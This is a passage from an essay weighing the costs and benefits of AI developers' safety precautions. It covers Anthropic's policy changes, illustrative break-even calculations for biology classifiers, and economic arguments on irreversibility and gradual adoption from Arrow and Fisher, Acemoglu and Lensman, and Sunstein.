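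Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. The company had no product on the market at the time.

Both cases show that a developer can sometimes stop while its rivals continue, at least for weeks or months, but not that it could stop for the years that the highest level of security might take. A discretionary pause is also less useful to others than a promise, because rivals cannot count on it. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to answer that.

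### The critics' reply

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives the new policy qualified support in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a real drawback of the honest approach, because Anthropic's original policy was influential partly because other developers copied it.

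A more basic criticism concerns Anthropic's reason for staying near the front of AI development. The company wants to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company and less well, though it still works, for others. He wants the industry to slow down but considers halting AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

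In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race towards superintelligence, because even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He also argues that the case for racing to be first is weaker if a company can set an example from second place.

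The dispute depends on how much Anthropic causes other companies to work more carefully and how much it causes them to move faster, both of which are hard to measure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their own frameworks after Anthropic's first one, but Anthropic's more capable models may have affected their plans just as much. The collective-action argument is therefore a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but it gives little support for assuming that keeping pace with other companies is harmless.

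### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation helps to show when a safeguard is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, and *q* the chance in any year that someone carries out an attack with its help if it is. Let *r* be the share of those attacks that the safeguard prevents, and *H* the loss from one attack. The safeguard is worth having if

p × q × r × H > its yearly cost.

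All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work it blocks. It prevents half of all attacks, and an attack would cost $1 trillion. The table gives the chance of danger at which the safeguard just pays for itself:

| Yearly chance of an attack if the model is dangerous (*q*) | Yearly benefit if the model is certainly dangerous | Break-even *p* |
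|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | 100% |

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard breaks even when the developer sees a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and the developer should switch it on if the chance is any higher. That supports acting on a fairly weak suspicion, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the same safeguard breaks even only if the developer is certain the model is dangerous. People who agree about every test result could still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *q*.

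Nobody has measured *q*, and nobody will be able to learn it from experience soon. A dangerous model would have a 99% chance of causing no attack in ten years if *q* were 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 99.9% chance if it were 1 in 10,000. Ten years without an attack would therefore be little help in telling the two rates apart. Ruling out the higher one with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

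Laboratory trials such as Active Site's can improve the estimate of *p* because they measure whether a model helps novices. They provide little evidence about how many people want to build a biological weapon or would persist through months of failure. Monitoring user accounts for serious attempts would provide more, which is another reason to start monitoring before blocking requests.

The break-even chance of danger also depends on *r*, which might fall from 50% to 5% if attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards. At a *q* of 1 in 1,000, the break-even chance would then rise from 10% to 100%. Anthropic's collective-action argument is relevant to *r* because one company's safeguard prevents fewer attacks when its rivals have none.

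Cost matters just as much, and it is the number developers can do the most to change. With the same *q* and *r* again at 50%, a narrow classifier costing $5 million a year would be worth running for a 1% chance of danger, while a broad ban costing $500 million in lost research would be worthwhile only if the model were certainly dangerous. The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers has therefore strengthened the case for early action more than many of its tests have.

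The calculation treats a $1 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times worse than a $1 billion loss. Many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster that society might not recover from, and that preference strengthens the case for the safeguard.

### The value of keeping options open

AI developers should hold decisions they can't reverse to a higher standard than ones they can. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. They showed that if development is irreversible and people will later learn more about its costs and benefits, a positive expected return isn't enough to justify developing now, because doing so prevents people from using what they learn. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

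Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision, because nobody can recall them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is harmless with a probability of 90%. Publishing it brings $100 million in benefits if it is harmless and a loss of $400 million if it is dangerous. Waiting a year costs a fifth of the benefits:

| Choice | If harmless | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
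| Publish now | +$100 million | −$400 million | +$50 million |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, then decide | +$80 million | 0 | +$72 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | +$80 million | −$400 million | +$32 million |
| Host it now and withdraw it if it proves dangerous | +$90 million | −$40 million | +$77 million |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour it. Waiting is still better, but only if the developer uses the time to run new tests and learns something from them. Economists call the $40 million difference between waiting with and without learning the quasi-option value.

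Hosting does best in this example because the company can stop the harm early. That assumption is reasonable for many kinds of hacking, but in biology a single user might do all the damage before anyone noticed. If the loss from hosting were also $400 million, hosting's expected value would fall to $41 million, and waiting would be better.

Delay can also destroy options. If a drug arrives a year late, it cannot help the people who died in that year. In the example, if waiting eliminated half of the benefits instead of a fifth, it would be worth $45 million and the developer should publish immediately. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports whichever choice closes off fewer options, which is not necessarily the cautious one.

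Most deployment safeguards do well by this standard because a developer can remove them. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology in June and lifted most of the block in August. Some users got worse answers for two months, but the company could still choose between strict and loose rules. A safeguard has this advantage only if the developer would remove it when the evidence supported doing so. If a classifier will stay on whatever the evidence, the developer should treat the loss to users as permanent.

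### Testing the result

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related conclusion with a fuller model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that adopt it may be unable to switch back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as time passes without a disaster and one seems less likely.

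Surprisingly, faster improvement is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage it could cause would be large and would grow with its productivity. Better technology is more useful, but society also has more to lose if it comes to depend on something dangerous. This counts against the common argument that AI is improving too quickly for anyone to be cautious.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. In the break-even calculation, if a developer expected to bear only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, then at a *q* of 1 in 1,000 the safeguard would break even for society at a 10% chance of danger, but for the developer only at 100%. The developer does not bear all the harm its safeguards cause either, since a patient who never gets a new drug will not know which classifier delayed it.

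Their model supports a staged release more than a complete halt. It also depends on people learning about the danger in the meantime. If they learn mainly by using the technology, slow adoption also slows learning, and a developer would do better to release an AI system to a limited group and study what happens than to withhold it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. He thinks people overlook this because they focus on vivid dangers and neglect the less visible harm that precautions cause.

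The break-even calculation can include his objection. Suppose that blocking virology questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of delaying a scientist who would have prevented a $1 trillion epidemic. That adds an expected $100 million a year to the cost of the safeguard, bringing it to $150 million. At a *q* of 1 in 1,000, the break-even chance of danger rises from 10% to 30%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is as speculative as *q*, so a developer that includes one in its reasoning has no good reason to leave out the other.

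Sunstein accepts some precaution. He proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks when nobody can assign them probabilities, and developers describe biological attacks in similar terms. Even then, he wants people to consider the precaution's burdens and the new risks it creates. By that standard, a classifier that blocks detailed weapons instructions and adds about 1% to computing costs is easy to justify. A ban on most professional biology is much harder to defend, unless the developer keeps it short and gives scientists a quick way to get an exemption.
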